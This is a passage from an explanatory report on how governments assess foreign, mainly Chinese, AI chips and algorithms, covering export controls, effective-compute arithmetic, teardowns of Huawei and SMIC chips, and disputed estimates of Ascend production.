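# What governments know about foreign AI chips and algorithms, and whether intelligence can fill the gaps

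## What would a government need to know about a rival's chips and algorithms?

How capable an artificial intelligence (AI) model is depends on the specialised computer chips it runs on and the methods developers use to train and operate it. Governments that treat AI as a strategic technology try to learn how advanced other countries are in both. The best-documented case is what the United States knows about China, though China also collects information on American chips and models.

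Much of the demand for such knowledge comes from export controls, which are legal rules that require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, traces the repeated changes to the rules for AI chips: broad limits on sales to China in October 2022, tighter ones in 2023, an extension in April 2025 to the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold for the Chinese market, and a partial loosening later that year. Officials who set such limits have to judge what Chinese firms can already make, because if those firms can match a banned chip in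 quality and volume, American exporters lose sales and the ban denies China very little.

Defence planners want to know whether a rival's armed forces have working AI in their weapons and command systems, and how well it performs. Diplomats considering a treaty to limit the training of large models need to know whether they would notice a breach.

### What makes up an AI chip

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train and run AI models, which requires enormous numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. Its core is one or more dies, rectangles of patterned silicon cut from a wafer that is usually 300 mm across. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the dies hold the model's numbers and feed them to the arithmetic circuits through dense wiring inside the package. Other links connect the chips to each other, because a large model needs thousands of them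 working together. Software translates the model's arithmetic into instructions for the particular chip and schedules the movement of data. A fast die with too little memory, slow links or inefficient software spends much of its time waiting for data.

Few companies do more than one part of this work. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides it into design, fabrication and packaging. Nvidia, Google and Huawei design chips, and an advanced design takes a year or longer. Google also works with a long-running design partner, Broadcom, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-component data. The finished design files go to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the world's AI chips. US controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it relies on a separate supply chain;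 China's leading foundry is SMIC. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the HBM, and a packaging plant then mounts the dies and memory together. The brand on the package therefore doesn't show who made the parts inside, but investigators can look into each of these firms separately, and governments can apply controls to each.

The scarcest component limits how many AI chips a country can produce. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging capacity held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory did so afterwards. An analyst who counts only dies can therefore overestimate the number of finished chips. The analyst also needs to know the yield, the share of dies or finished chips that work, at more than one stage, because failed packaging can ruin a good die and the memory attached to it. Examining a factory's chips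 under a microscope may not reveal its yield, since the chips it sells can look identical whether one die in five works or four in five do.

Foundries name their manufacturing generations, or process nodes, with labels such as "7 nm". Samuel Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* explains how these labels stopped matching any dimension on the chip. Until the mid-1990s, the label roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current. By 2011, Intel's "22 nm" transistors had 26 nm gates, and "5 nm" chips space their gates 48 nm apart. Companies also number their generations differently, so one version of Intel's "10 nm" process packed transistors about as densely as TSMC's "7 nm". An official who hears that a Chinese foundry has reached "5 nm" learns roughly which generation the foundry claims to have matched, but not its yield, the share of its chips that work.

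### What "algorithm" covers

When applied to a rival's AI, the word "algorithm" has to cover more than its ordinary meaning, a step-by-step procedure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes most of the parts involved. A model has an architecture, the layout of its calculations, and most leading models use one called the transformer. Developers gather and clean training data, train the model on it for weeks or months (pre-training), and then refine the model with narrower examples and with rewards for good answers (post-training). This produces a set of weights, the numbers that the model has learned.

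How a developer runs the finished model also matters. A model that writes out long intermediate reasoning before it answers uses more computing power and does better on hard problems. Developers also add search tools, filters and "scaffolding" (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps). ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface and web access.

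A foreign government can have one of these pieces without the rest. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can then study the architecture and test the model freely, but the download does not include the training data or the recipe. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, does not require the other model's weights. Researchers have used it to refine highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones, so a foreign government may be able to reproduce some of a model's abilities from its text outputs alone.

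A rival's chip production is easier to track than its algorithms. A rival can learn a good deal about a chip design through reverse engineering or theft, but production also requires machines, materials, design software and experienced staff, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*. Those are large, expensive and hard to hide. An algorithm requires none of them, and an engineer can carry it abroad in memory. A developer can also change it overnight without anyone outside noticing.

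### Existence, quality, quantity and use

People debating a rival's AI in public tend to treat four questions as one: what exists, how good it is, how much of it there is, and what its owners use it for.

If a Chinese company shows a new accelerator at a trade fair, one specimen is enough to establish that the chip exists. To learn how good it is, someone has to measure its speed, memory and links to other chips, preferably while it runs a real model. How many the company can make depends on yield, memory supply and packaging capacity, none of which can be learned by examining the specimen. Nor can an examination show whether the chips will go to a bank or a weapons laboratory. Headlines announcing that China has "broken through" usually rest on evidence that a chip exists, but readers take them to mean that China can make many of them.

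With algorithms, by contrast, the hardest thing to establish can be whether a model exists, because a company may keep its best model for its own staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about such internal systems. Quality is easier to assess once a model is public, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests foreign models as well as American ones. The number of copies hardly matters, since copying a model costs almost nothing. A country that already has a good model is limited instead by the number of chips it can run the model on. Identifying a model may not reveal how it is used, because the same open-weight model may run both a shopping assistant and a military planning tool.

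### Effective compute

Analysts who want a single figure for what a country or a company can do with its AI hardware often use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Written out in full:

effective compute = number of chips × performance per chip × share of that performance achieved × running time × algorithmic efficiency

Multiplying the first four factors gives a count of arithmetic operations. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills gaps in its database, does this for iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's ImageGPT model. OpenAI had reported that training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip. At 30 per cent of the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, and with 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to about 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. The 30 per cent is an assumption (large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50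 per cent), and so is the number format, which determines the peak speed. The margin of error is much wider when the evidence is thinner. Epoch AI classes its estimate for GPT-4, an American model and one of the most discussed ever made, as "speculative", allowing an error of up to 31 times in either direction, because the training time and hardware are known only from second-hand reports.

A figure for performance per chip should specify the numerical precision and the task. Halving the number of bits used to represent each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, so an analyst who compares the 8-bit speed of one country's chips with the 16-bit speed of another's will be off by about a factor of two, even if both figures are correct. The task matters because capacity can grow at different rates for different uses. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents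 had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

Algorithmic efficiency is a ratio. If a new method reaches a given test score with a quarter of the operations an older one needed, it is four times as efficient. Effective compute therefore has no meaning without both a reference model and a measure of performance, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out.

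The following table uses invented numbers to show what an intelligence analyst might believe about a rival that is about to train one large model.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 50,000 | 200,000 | 4 |
| Performance per chip (operations per second) | 0.6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 |
| Share of performance achieved | 30% | 50% | 1.67 |
| Running time | 60 days | 120 days | 2 |
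| Algorithmic efficiency (reference model = 1) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Effective compute (reference-model operations) | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 × 10²⁷ | 200 |

The ratios in the last column multiply, so the highest result is 200 times the lowest even though each of the five ranges looks reasonable. An agency that learned the exact number of chips would cut that factor to 50. Learning the exact algorithmic efficiency instead would cut it to 20.

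The five guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so a factor of 200 overstates the uncertainty. If each range is a 90 per cent interval and the errors are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the logarithm of the combined width is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the individual widths. The 90 per cent interval for the product then spans a factor of about 17. The widest range, algorithmic efficiency, matters even more under this method. Knowing it perfectly would narrow the interval to a factor of about 5, while a perfect chip count would narrow it only to 12.

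The invented widths seem fair compared with published estimates, and the width of ten in the last row is, if anything, modest. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 spans a factor of more than five. For algorithms, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times for a single year's improvement, a factor of 25, with the caveat that the guess might change from day to day.

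The formula treats algorithmic efficiency as a fixed multiplier, but some methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs. In experiments reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the transformer's efficiency advantage over an older architecture grew from about 6 times at 10¹⁵ operations to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Those runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the trend may not hold at the size of a leading model. If it does hold, even roughly, an analyst who gets the chip count wrong will also misjudge the efficiency, so the two errors won't be independent.

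Efficiency in training a model is also different from efficiency in running it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that the efficiency of running models bears most directly on how many automated researchers a developer could put to work, whereas most published estimates concern training. A government worried about how many AI agents a rival could run could easily rely on training estimates by mistake.

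An analyst could also count the same improvement twice, for example by recording better software for moving data between chips as both a higher share of the chips' peak performance and a gain in algorithmic efficiency. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) warns of a related confusion, in which a changed definition of compute hides engineering gains.

Some decisions don't require the last factor. An official deciding how many chips to license for export cares about the rival's shortage of hardware, and the first four rows are enough to assess that. But the figures in those rows go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2018, through faster chips, more chips and longer training runs.

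### Where the information comes from

The official American list of intelligence sources, in ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* (the Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the country's intelligence agencies), names six kinds. Those that matter most for chips and algorithms are these:

- Human sources are people who pass on what they know, and most of this collection is overt, through debriefings and military attachés, despite its association with spying.
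- Intercepted communications, or signals intelligence, include messages between people and signals between machines.
- Imagery, from satellites and aircraft, includes radar pictures as well as photographs.
- Open sources are anything publicly available, from scientific papers and budget documents to company accounts and commercial satellite pictures.

In arms control, "national technical means" are a state's own satellites and sensors, which can watch another state without its cooperation. Another method, location verification, is possible for exported chips. It involves checking where a chip is, for example by timing its replies to servers at known places.

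The ODNI list has no separate entry for acquired equipment, but studying such equipment has long been part of technical intelligence, the collection and analysis of information on foreign science, technology and equipment. The Department of Defense's *Foreign Materiel Program* (2006) made it policy to acquire and exploit foreign weapons, along with software and commercial goods that might have a military use. Anyone who can buy an AI chip on open sale can send it for a teardown, in which engineers take it apart and image its dies to learn how they were made and by whom.

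## How does a government find out what is inside a foreign chip?

To do a teardown, a laboratory first has to get the chip. Phone chips are easy to get because anyone can buy a phone in a Chinese shop and post it abroad. Huawei sells its Ascend AI chips mostly inside data-centre equipment, so a foreign laboratory usually needs a reseller or a willing owner. Private firms do most of the teardowns that become public. The best known is TechInsights, a research company in Ottawa that sells its findings to subscribers. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, announced its own teardown laboratory in Oregon in June 2026. A few enthusiasts also post photographs of dies online under pseudonyms. A government can buy the companies' reports or give samples to its own laboratories.

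### From package to circuit

How closely a laboratory examines a chip depends on what it needs to find out. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system for attacks on hardware, distinguishes between listing a product's components, measuring how a factory made a chip, and recovering the chip's circuit. Nearly all the public findings about Chinese chips come from the first two, which take far less work than recovering the circuit.

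Technicians first record the markings on the package, which may include a part number and the week of assembly, and then open it. Acid dissolves the plastic that covers most chips, but a metal lid over several dies has to be milled off, according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. Technicians can often identify the maker from the bare dies. For example, the Samsung memory in one recent Huawei phone has the letters SEC on the silicon.

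To find out which process made a die, the laboratory cuts down through it, from the wiring on top to the transistors at the bottom. This ruins the sample but exposes the thickness and material of every layer. Technicians then measure the pitch, the distance from one wire or transistor gate to the next, with an electron microscope because the features are too small for an optical one. They look for a match in a database of known processes. A laboratory without such a database can measure the die but may not be able to name the process, so firms that have been taking chips apart for decades have an advantage.

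To recover the circuit, analysts remove the die's layers one at a time, by etching, polishing or bombarding them with ions, and image each layer before removing the next. An electron microscope sees only a small area at once, so one layer can take up to 1,000 overlapping images. Software stitches these together, aligns the layers, and picks out the wires and transistors. The result is a netlist, a list of every logic gate and what it connects to, which analysts still have to interpret. A speck of dust can hide a wire, and etching for a few seconds too long can destroy a layer. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip, and that people will have to keep correcting the software's mistakes by hand.

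Public figures for the cost of each stage are scarce, but the preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) examined only one region of a PC processor, and estimated that imaging and processing the whole layout would take several months. Academic work is well behind the industry. Karadağ and colleagues could place 40 of the survey's papers on a timeline of process nodes. Most of these dealt with chips between 180 nm and 28 nm, only four with the generations that began around 2012, and none with the newest kind of transistor. State laboratories may be well ahead of academic ones, since national security agencies are among the main users of the technique and have little reason to publish.

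IARPA, the research-funding agency of the American intelligence community, set up a programme called RAVEN to cut the time it takes to image a whole modern chip to a matter of weeks. X-rays are one candidate because they can pass through a chip's layers without anyone having to strip them off. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes three-dimensional images of a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough for the smallest transistors. But the sample was a sliver cut from the chip, less than 5 micrometres across, and collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). At that rate, a phone processor of 140 square millimetres would take about 32,000 years. An upgrade to the institute's X-ray source could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, which would reduce the time for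 the processor to about 800 years.

The Swiss group has also imaged a flat chip without cutting a piece out of it, at a coarser resolution of 18.9 nm. Equipment that fits in an ordinary laboratory has even coarser resolution. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describe imaging a tiny region of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours using their previous detector. Their resolution of 75 to 80 nm is too coarse to distinguish the finest wires in Huawei's recent phone chips, which repeat every 32.5 nm. For now, X-rays are useful for inspecting a chosen spot, but recovering the whole circuit requires destroying the chip.

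### What teardowns of Huawei's chips found

Huawei launched its Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. SMIC had made the phone's processor on a 7 nm process called N+2, although Washington had designed its controls to keep SMIC from making anything more advanced than 10 nm. SMIC used deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which need several passes to print the finest layers, rather than the newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. EUV machines print very fine features in a single pass, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

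Some of the surprise was avoidable, because officials could have known in 2022 that SMIC had a 7 nm process. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that SMIC was selling 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier. Mining chips are easier to make because they contain little dense memory. The phone then showed that SMIC could also use the process for a complicated chip that Huawei expected to sell in the millions.

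TechInsights took apart a laptop that Huawei began selling in December 2023 and reported in January 2024 that TSMC had made its processor, the Kirin 9006C. Huawei had described the chip as 5 nm, and commentators had wondered whether SMIC had advanced another generation. The package dated from around the third quarter of 2020, just before US rules ended TSMC's supply to Huawei, so the laptop was evidence of a stockpile and not of what Chinese manufacturers could make.

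The same ambiguity can occur inside a single package. TrendForce's *Huawei’s 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) describes a teardown of a Huawei server processor by a pseudonymous analyst, Kurnalsalts. The computing dies reportedly came from TSMC's 5 nm process, and a larger input/output die came from SMIC. An investigator who examined only one type of die and assumed the other had the same maker would have been wrong.

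For AI chips, the most important case is the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator in 2025. TechInsights examined several samples and concluded that TSMC had manufactured the dies. It also found an older type of high-bandwidth memory, with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, as Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported on 3 October. Huawei had obtained the TSMC dies through an intermediary, despite the export controls. Each 910C with a TSMC die therefore came from a finite stock, whose size is disputed, and was not evidence of what SMIC could produce.

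A photograph of a die shows its size and core count, but identifying the manufacturing process takes a cross-section. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* describes pictures that Kurnalsalts published of two earlier chips in the Ascend 910 family. They show that the original 910, which TSMC made, has 32 processor cores on a die of 456 square millimetres, and that the later 910B has 25 cores on 666 square millimetres. Observers believed that SMIC had made the 910B, partly because its larger die suggested a less dense process. But the 910C's dies have about the same area as the 910B's, by Epoch AI's figures, and TechInsights traced the 910C's dies to TSMC, so a photograph would not have settled who made them.

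### Measuring SMIC's newest process

Huawei's Mate 80 phones, which went on sale in late 2025, contain a processor called the Kirin 9030. Observers had guessed that it was made with a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) showed that December that SMIC had used a new process, N+3, which was developed from its 7 nm technology and is much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

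SemiAnalysis later published enough measurements for an outsider to follow the reasoning. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, compared the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process. In both, the designers lay out logic gates in rows, so the area of a basic cell is proportional to the gate pitch multiplied by the height of the row:

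- SMIC N+3: 57 nm × 228 nm = 12,996 nm²
- TSMC N6: 57 nm × 240 nm = 13,680 nm²

The second figure is 1.05 times the first. Ahmad and Wagner calculate transistor densities in the same ratio, 113.4 million per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. Their figures for SMIC's previous process, N+2, imply a gate pitch of about 63 nm and a row height of 252 nm, which multiply to 15,876 nm². N+3 therefore fits about 22 per cent more cells into the same area, a difference too large to be measurement error.

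A correct measurement can still mislead. The finest wires in the Kirin 9030, a phone chip made by SMIC, have a pitch of 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop chips. SMIC has therefore overtaken Intel on wire spacing, but this comparison is selective, and Ahmad and Wagner call their own headline cherry-picked for that reason. The chip performs much less well than its wire spacing suggests. Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more integer work on 1 watt than the Kirin's fastest core does on 4.5 watts.

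The cross-sections also have limits as evidence about the factory. The shape and spacing of the wires show whether SMIC needed two or four patterning steps to print them, but Ahmad and Wagner don't claim that they reveal the wavelength of light used. The evidence that SMIC works without EUV machines comes mainly from the history of who has been allowed to buy them. Some of the smallest dimensions also come from a handful of cuts, and it is easy to cut in the wrong place. Ahmad and Wagner took one slice for an unusual kind of logic, but a chemical analysis showed that it was the adjacent memory.

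### What Huawei discloses, and how to test it

Huawei publishes a good deal about its own chips. In September 2025 it presented a schedule for its AI chips through 2028. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) lists the Ascend 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT for the fourth quarter, the 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028. The schedule is useful to a foreign government, but Huawei chose what to include and left out the facts that an export-control official would most want. Tom's Hardware noted that the company had not said which foundry would make the 950, how it would package the chip, or how it made the "in-house" HBM, one of the main selling points.

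Huawei launched the 950PR on schedule on 20 March 2026, together with an accelerator card built on it, the Atlas 350. The card's specifications were below what Huawei had promised, which was 128 GB of memory, 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 2 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) in a 4-bit format. TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) gives 112 GB, 1.4 terabytes per second and 1.56 petaflops for the card, which is 12.5 per cent lower on the first two measures and 22 per cent lower on the third. Huawei may have switched off parts of the chip for this product, perhaps so that it could sell imperfect chips, and a better version may exist. All of these figures come from Huawei, so an outsider who wants to know how fast the card runs has to test it.

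The type of memory is also uncertain. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something closer to the slower memory in phones instead of HBM. Its evidence is that the chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and that a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the computing dies to be HBM. Examining a cross-section under a microscope would settle this in an afternoon, but nobody seems to have published a teardown of any chip in the Ascend 950 series.

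Outsiders have been quicker to test Huawei's claims about a technique it calls LogicFolding. Ahmad and Wagner describe it as splitting a single block of logic across two dies and bonding them face to face, so that signals have less far to travel. Li and Ma (2026), in *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compared this to replacing a single-storey flat with a duplex. According to Deng (2026), in *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*, a Huawei paper in July 2026 described a phone chip that used the technique. The chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale two months later, in September.

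The Chinese reviewers Geekerwan then opened one. Downing (2026) reported in October that the lower die is mostly cache (fast on-chip memory) and input-output circuits (*Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). Bùi likens the design to an existing AMD one that stacks extra cache on a processor, but was impressed by the results (*Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*). So Huawei does stack two dies, but it seems to have folded much less logic than the name LogicFolding suggests.

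Other claims are true by a definition readers might not expect. Huawei says that by 2031 its chips will match the density of a "14A" process, a label for chips several generations beyond SMIC's. To calculate density, it counts the transistors in all the stacked dies but divides by the area of only one. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same method to an AMD accelerator due in 2026 and got 460 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with the 295 million Huawei plans for 2031.

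Huawei has said that its new phone chip contains no US-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*). A teardown can check the parts in the package, but not which machines and design software were used to make them. CSIS found in 2023 that every 7 nm factory in the world relied on American technology, so a chip with no American parts could still have depended on American equipment.

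### Yield, volume and chips not on sale

Working chips don't reveal how many others failed, so experts who agree about the physical evidence can still disagree about production. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights, which identified the N+3 process, judged it unsuitable for data-centre AI chips because the firm expected too few of the large dies to work. But Epoch AI believes Huawei is making the Ascend 950 on N+3, and its median estimate is that Huawei will produce about 1.07 million of them in 2026.

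The design of a chip gives some hints about its yield, the share of dies that work. Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950, and Epoch AI suspects this was to raise the yield. If defects occur at random, the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area, so a process that produced 30 per cent working dies at the larger size would produce about 48 per cent at the smaller one. The 30 per cent is an example, since Huawei's real figure isn't public.

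Taking a device apart also doesn't reveal production volume. The forecasts of Huawei's phone sales that CSIS quoted after the Mate 60 Pro launch came from industry analysts with contacts in the supply chain, and did not depend on a teardown.

A laboratory that has only a few samples also can't be sure that they represent the rest. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory in some Mate 80 Pro Max phones and memory from the Chinese company CXMT in others. If they had bought only one phone, they would have reported one supplier. The problem is more serious for the 910C, because TechInsights found TSMC dies in every sample it described, but Huawei may have put SMIC dies in others. If a laboratory picks *n* chips at random and all of them contain TSMC dies, it can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the share of chips with some other die is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That limit is 63 per cent with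 three samples and 26 per cent with ten, and getting it below 10 per cent takes 29. Real purchases are less informative than random ones, because chips from the same reseller may well come from the same batch.

Outsiders can't cut open a chip that isn't for sale, including any chip that a company makes only for its own use or for the armed forces. Ahmad and Wagner report that Huawei has phone processor cores running at 3.1 and 3.39 GHz in its laboratories and is aiming for about 5 GHz by 2031, but all of this information comes from Huawei.

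### How long the findings take

The table compares the earliest known date of production or sale with the date on which outsiders published a physical finding.

| Chip | Earliest known date | Published finding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's first 7 nm chips | July 2021 (possibly later) | July 2022 | Up to 12 months |
| Kirin 9030 | Early November 2025 (date on a memory package) | 8 December 2025 | 5 weeks |
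| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | None apparent by December 2026 | Over 8 months |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 7 September 2026 (launch) | By 7 October 2026 | At most 30 days |

The delays for the two Kirin phone chips look shorter than they were because the count starts late, from the date on a memory package for the 9030 and from the launch for the 9050 Pro. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the factory, and a phone company needs a stock of chips before it can launch a phone. The delay for the Kirin 9030 was probably four months or more if counted from the first production wafers. Delays are far longer if counted from the start of development. For example, SMIC was working on N+2 by early 2020, more than three years before the Mate 60 Pro.

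More detailed findings take longer. TechInsights identified the Kirin 9030's process in December 2025 and published its full analysis of the structure and materials, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026), the following March. A later TechInsights study, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, reconstructed how SMIC had patterned each layer, which a government would need to know to decide which machines to restrict.

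Paying customers get findings sooner than the public. TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had finished its first analyses of the Ascend 910C and released them to early-access subscribers, more than five weeks before the findings reached the press. The Chinese government evidently dislikes the results, as it put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity list" in October 2025 (Uanalyze, 2025). The listing may make samples harder to get, though the firm still published an analysis of the Kirin 9030 two months later.

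Phones also give some warning about AI chips. If Epoch AI is right about the Ascend 950, the N+3 process appeared in a phone on public sale some months before it appeared in an accelerator that few foreigners can obtain. A government that takes apart each new Huawei phone will probably know which process the next Ascend uses before it sees one.

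## Why do estimates of a rival's chip production disagree?

Taking apart a Huawei chip doesn't show how many were made, and analysts can't count the chips leaving the factory, so they estimate production from other facts. Their estimates differ widely even for the same company and year. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei would be able to make only 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Three months later *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) put the figure at 805,000 and called 200,000 much too low.

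### From wafers to finished chips

Most estimates rest on the same sum, whether or not their authors publish the working:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sets a ceiling on the result.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from early 2025, gives enough figures to estimate production of the Ascend 910C, which has two dies and eight stacks of HBM. CSIS's industry sources said SMIC, Huawei's foundry, was producing 20,000 wafers a month on its 7 nm process. Outsiders usually estimate wafer output from what people in the industry tell them and from equipment sales, which appear in equipment makers' accounts and customs records.

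Counting a chipmaker's machines can give a misleading estimate of its output, because the scarcest type of machine limits production. SMIC had enough lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month across two factories, and had planned to split production evenly between them. The factory making 7 nm chips was running at less than half of its planned share because SMIC lacked American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. CSIS's sources said that SMIC then obtained such tools from three other Chinese sites, including two companies that had told American suppliers they would make only less advanced chips. With the added tools, SMIC expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. An analyst relying on sales records would have placed those tools in the wrong factories.

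The number of dies per wafer is the most certain input, since it depends only on geometry. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 square millimetres and each die takes up 665.6. A standard formula subtracts the partial dies lost around the edge:

70,686 ÷ 665.6 − (π × 300) ÷ √(2 × 665.6) ≈ 106 − 26 = 80

CSIS also arrives at roughly 80.

The die yield is much less certain, because outsiders depend on people with access to the factory's figures. CSIS's sources put it at about 20 per cent, while the Financial Times, citing two people, reported about 40 per cent in February 2025. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work at reduced performance, in which case both figures could be correct.

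Phone chips provide a rough check on estimates of the AI die's yield. CSIS puts SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone processors at 50 to 70 per cent. One recent phone processor measures 137 square millimetres, and the AI die has 4.9 times that area. If defects occur at random, the AI die's yield should be the phone chip's yield raised to the power of 4.9, or 3 to 18 per cent. A 40 per cent yield on the AI die would imply about 83 per cent on the phone chip, which is above CSIS's range. The comparison favours CSIS's figure for flawless dies, but not decisively, because defects tend to cluster and a designer can switch off faulty cores.

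CSIS's sources also said that about 75 per cent of 910Cs survive packaging. The sum is then:

- 20,000 wafers a month × 12 = 240,000 wafers a year
- 240,000 × 80 = 19.2 million dies
- 19.2 million × 20% = 3.84 million working dies
- 3.84 million ÷ 2 = 1.92 million pairs
- 1.92 million × 75% = 1.44 million finished chips

CSIS's figures imply seven times Kessler's ceiling of 200,000 chips if SMIC uses every 7 nm wafer for Ascend chips. But SMIC also makes phone processors and chips for other customers on the same lines. The same figures give 200,000 chips if Ascend dies take 14 per cent of the wafers, and 800,000 if they take 56 per cent. Patel and colleagues say only that the share is relatively low. If every wafer went to Ascend chips, raising output to 50,000 wafers a month would give 3.6 million chips, and doubling the yield as well would give 7.2 million.

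The limited supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) lowers these totals. Huawei would have to assemble 1.92 million chips to finish 1.44 million, and that would take 15.4 million stacks of HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million foreign stacks. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month after the United States announced controls on HBM in December 2024, before the controls took full effect. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, was likely to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, regardless of how many dies SMIC could supply.

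Smuggled memory is harder to count. Epoch AI estimated the amount by treating any unusual increase in the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory as smuggling, then dividing the increase by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It describes the result as highly speculative.

### The dies from TSMC

As the teardowns showed, SMIC wasn't Huawei's only source of dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that more than 2.9 million Ascend dies came from TSMC. The analyst Lennart Heim estimates about 3 million, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, while government officials told CSIS that the number was above 2 million. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* said they hadn't been able to validate an allegation that Huawei had bought over $500 million of wafers for Ascend chips in a year.

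If 2.9 million is right, the dies would make about 1.09 million 910Cs after packaging losses, compared with 750,000 under CSIS's lower figure. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* converts the same 2.9 million dies into 800,000 of the older, single-die 910B and 1.05 million 910Cs. Its total of 1.85 million chips is higher because it includes single-die chips and leaves out packaging losses.

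With that stockpile, Huawei could have shipped hundreds of thousands of chips in 2025 even if SMIC had made none. An official who looked only at SMIC's factories would have underestimated how many chips Chinese customers were about to receive. Kessler's statement, as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, was about "production capacity". If he meant chips with Chinese-made dies, his figure is compatible with much larger shipments. But part of the disagreement would remain, because Patel and colleagues expected SMIC itself to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs.

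### The published figures side by side

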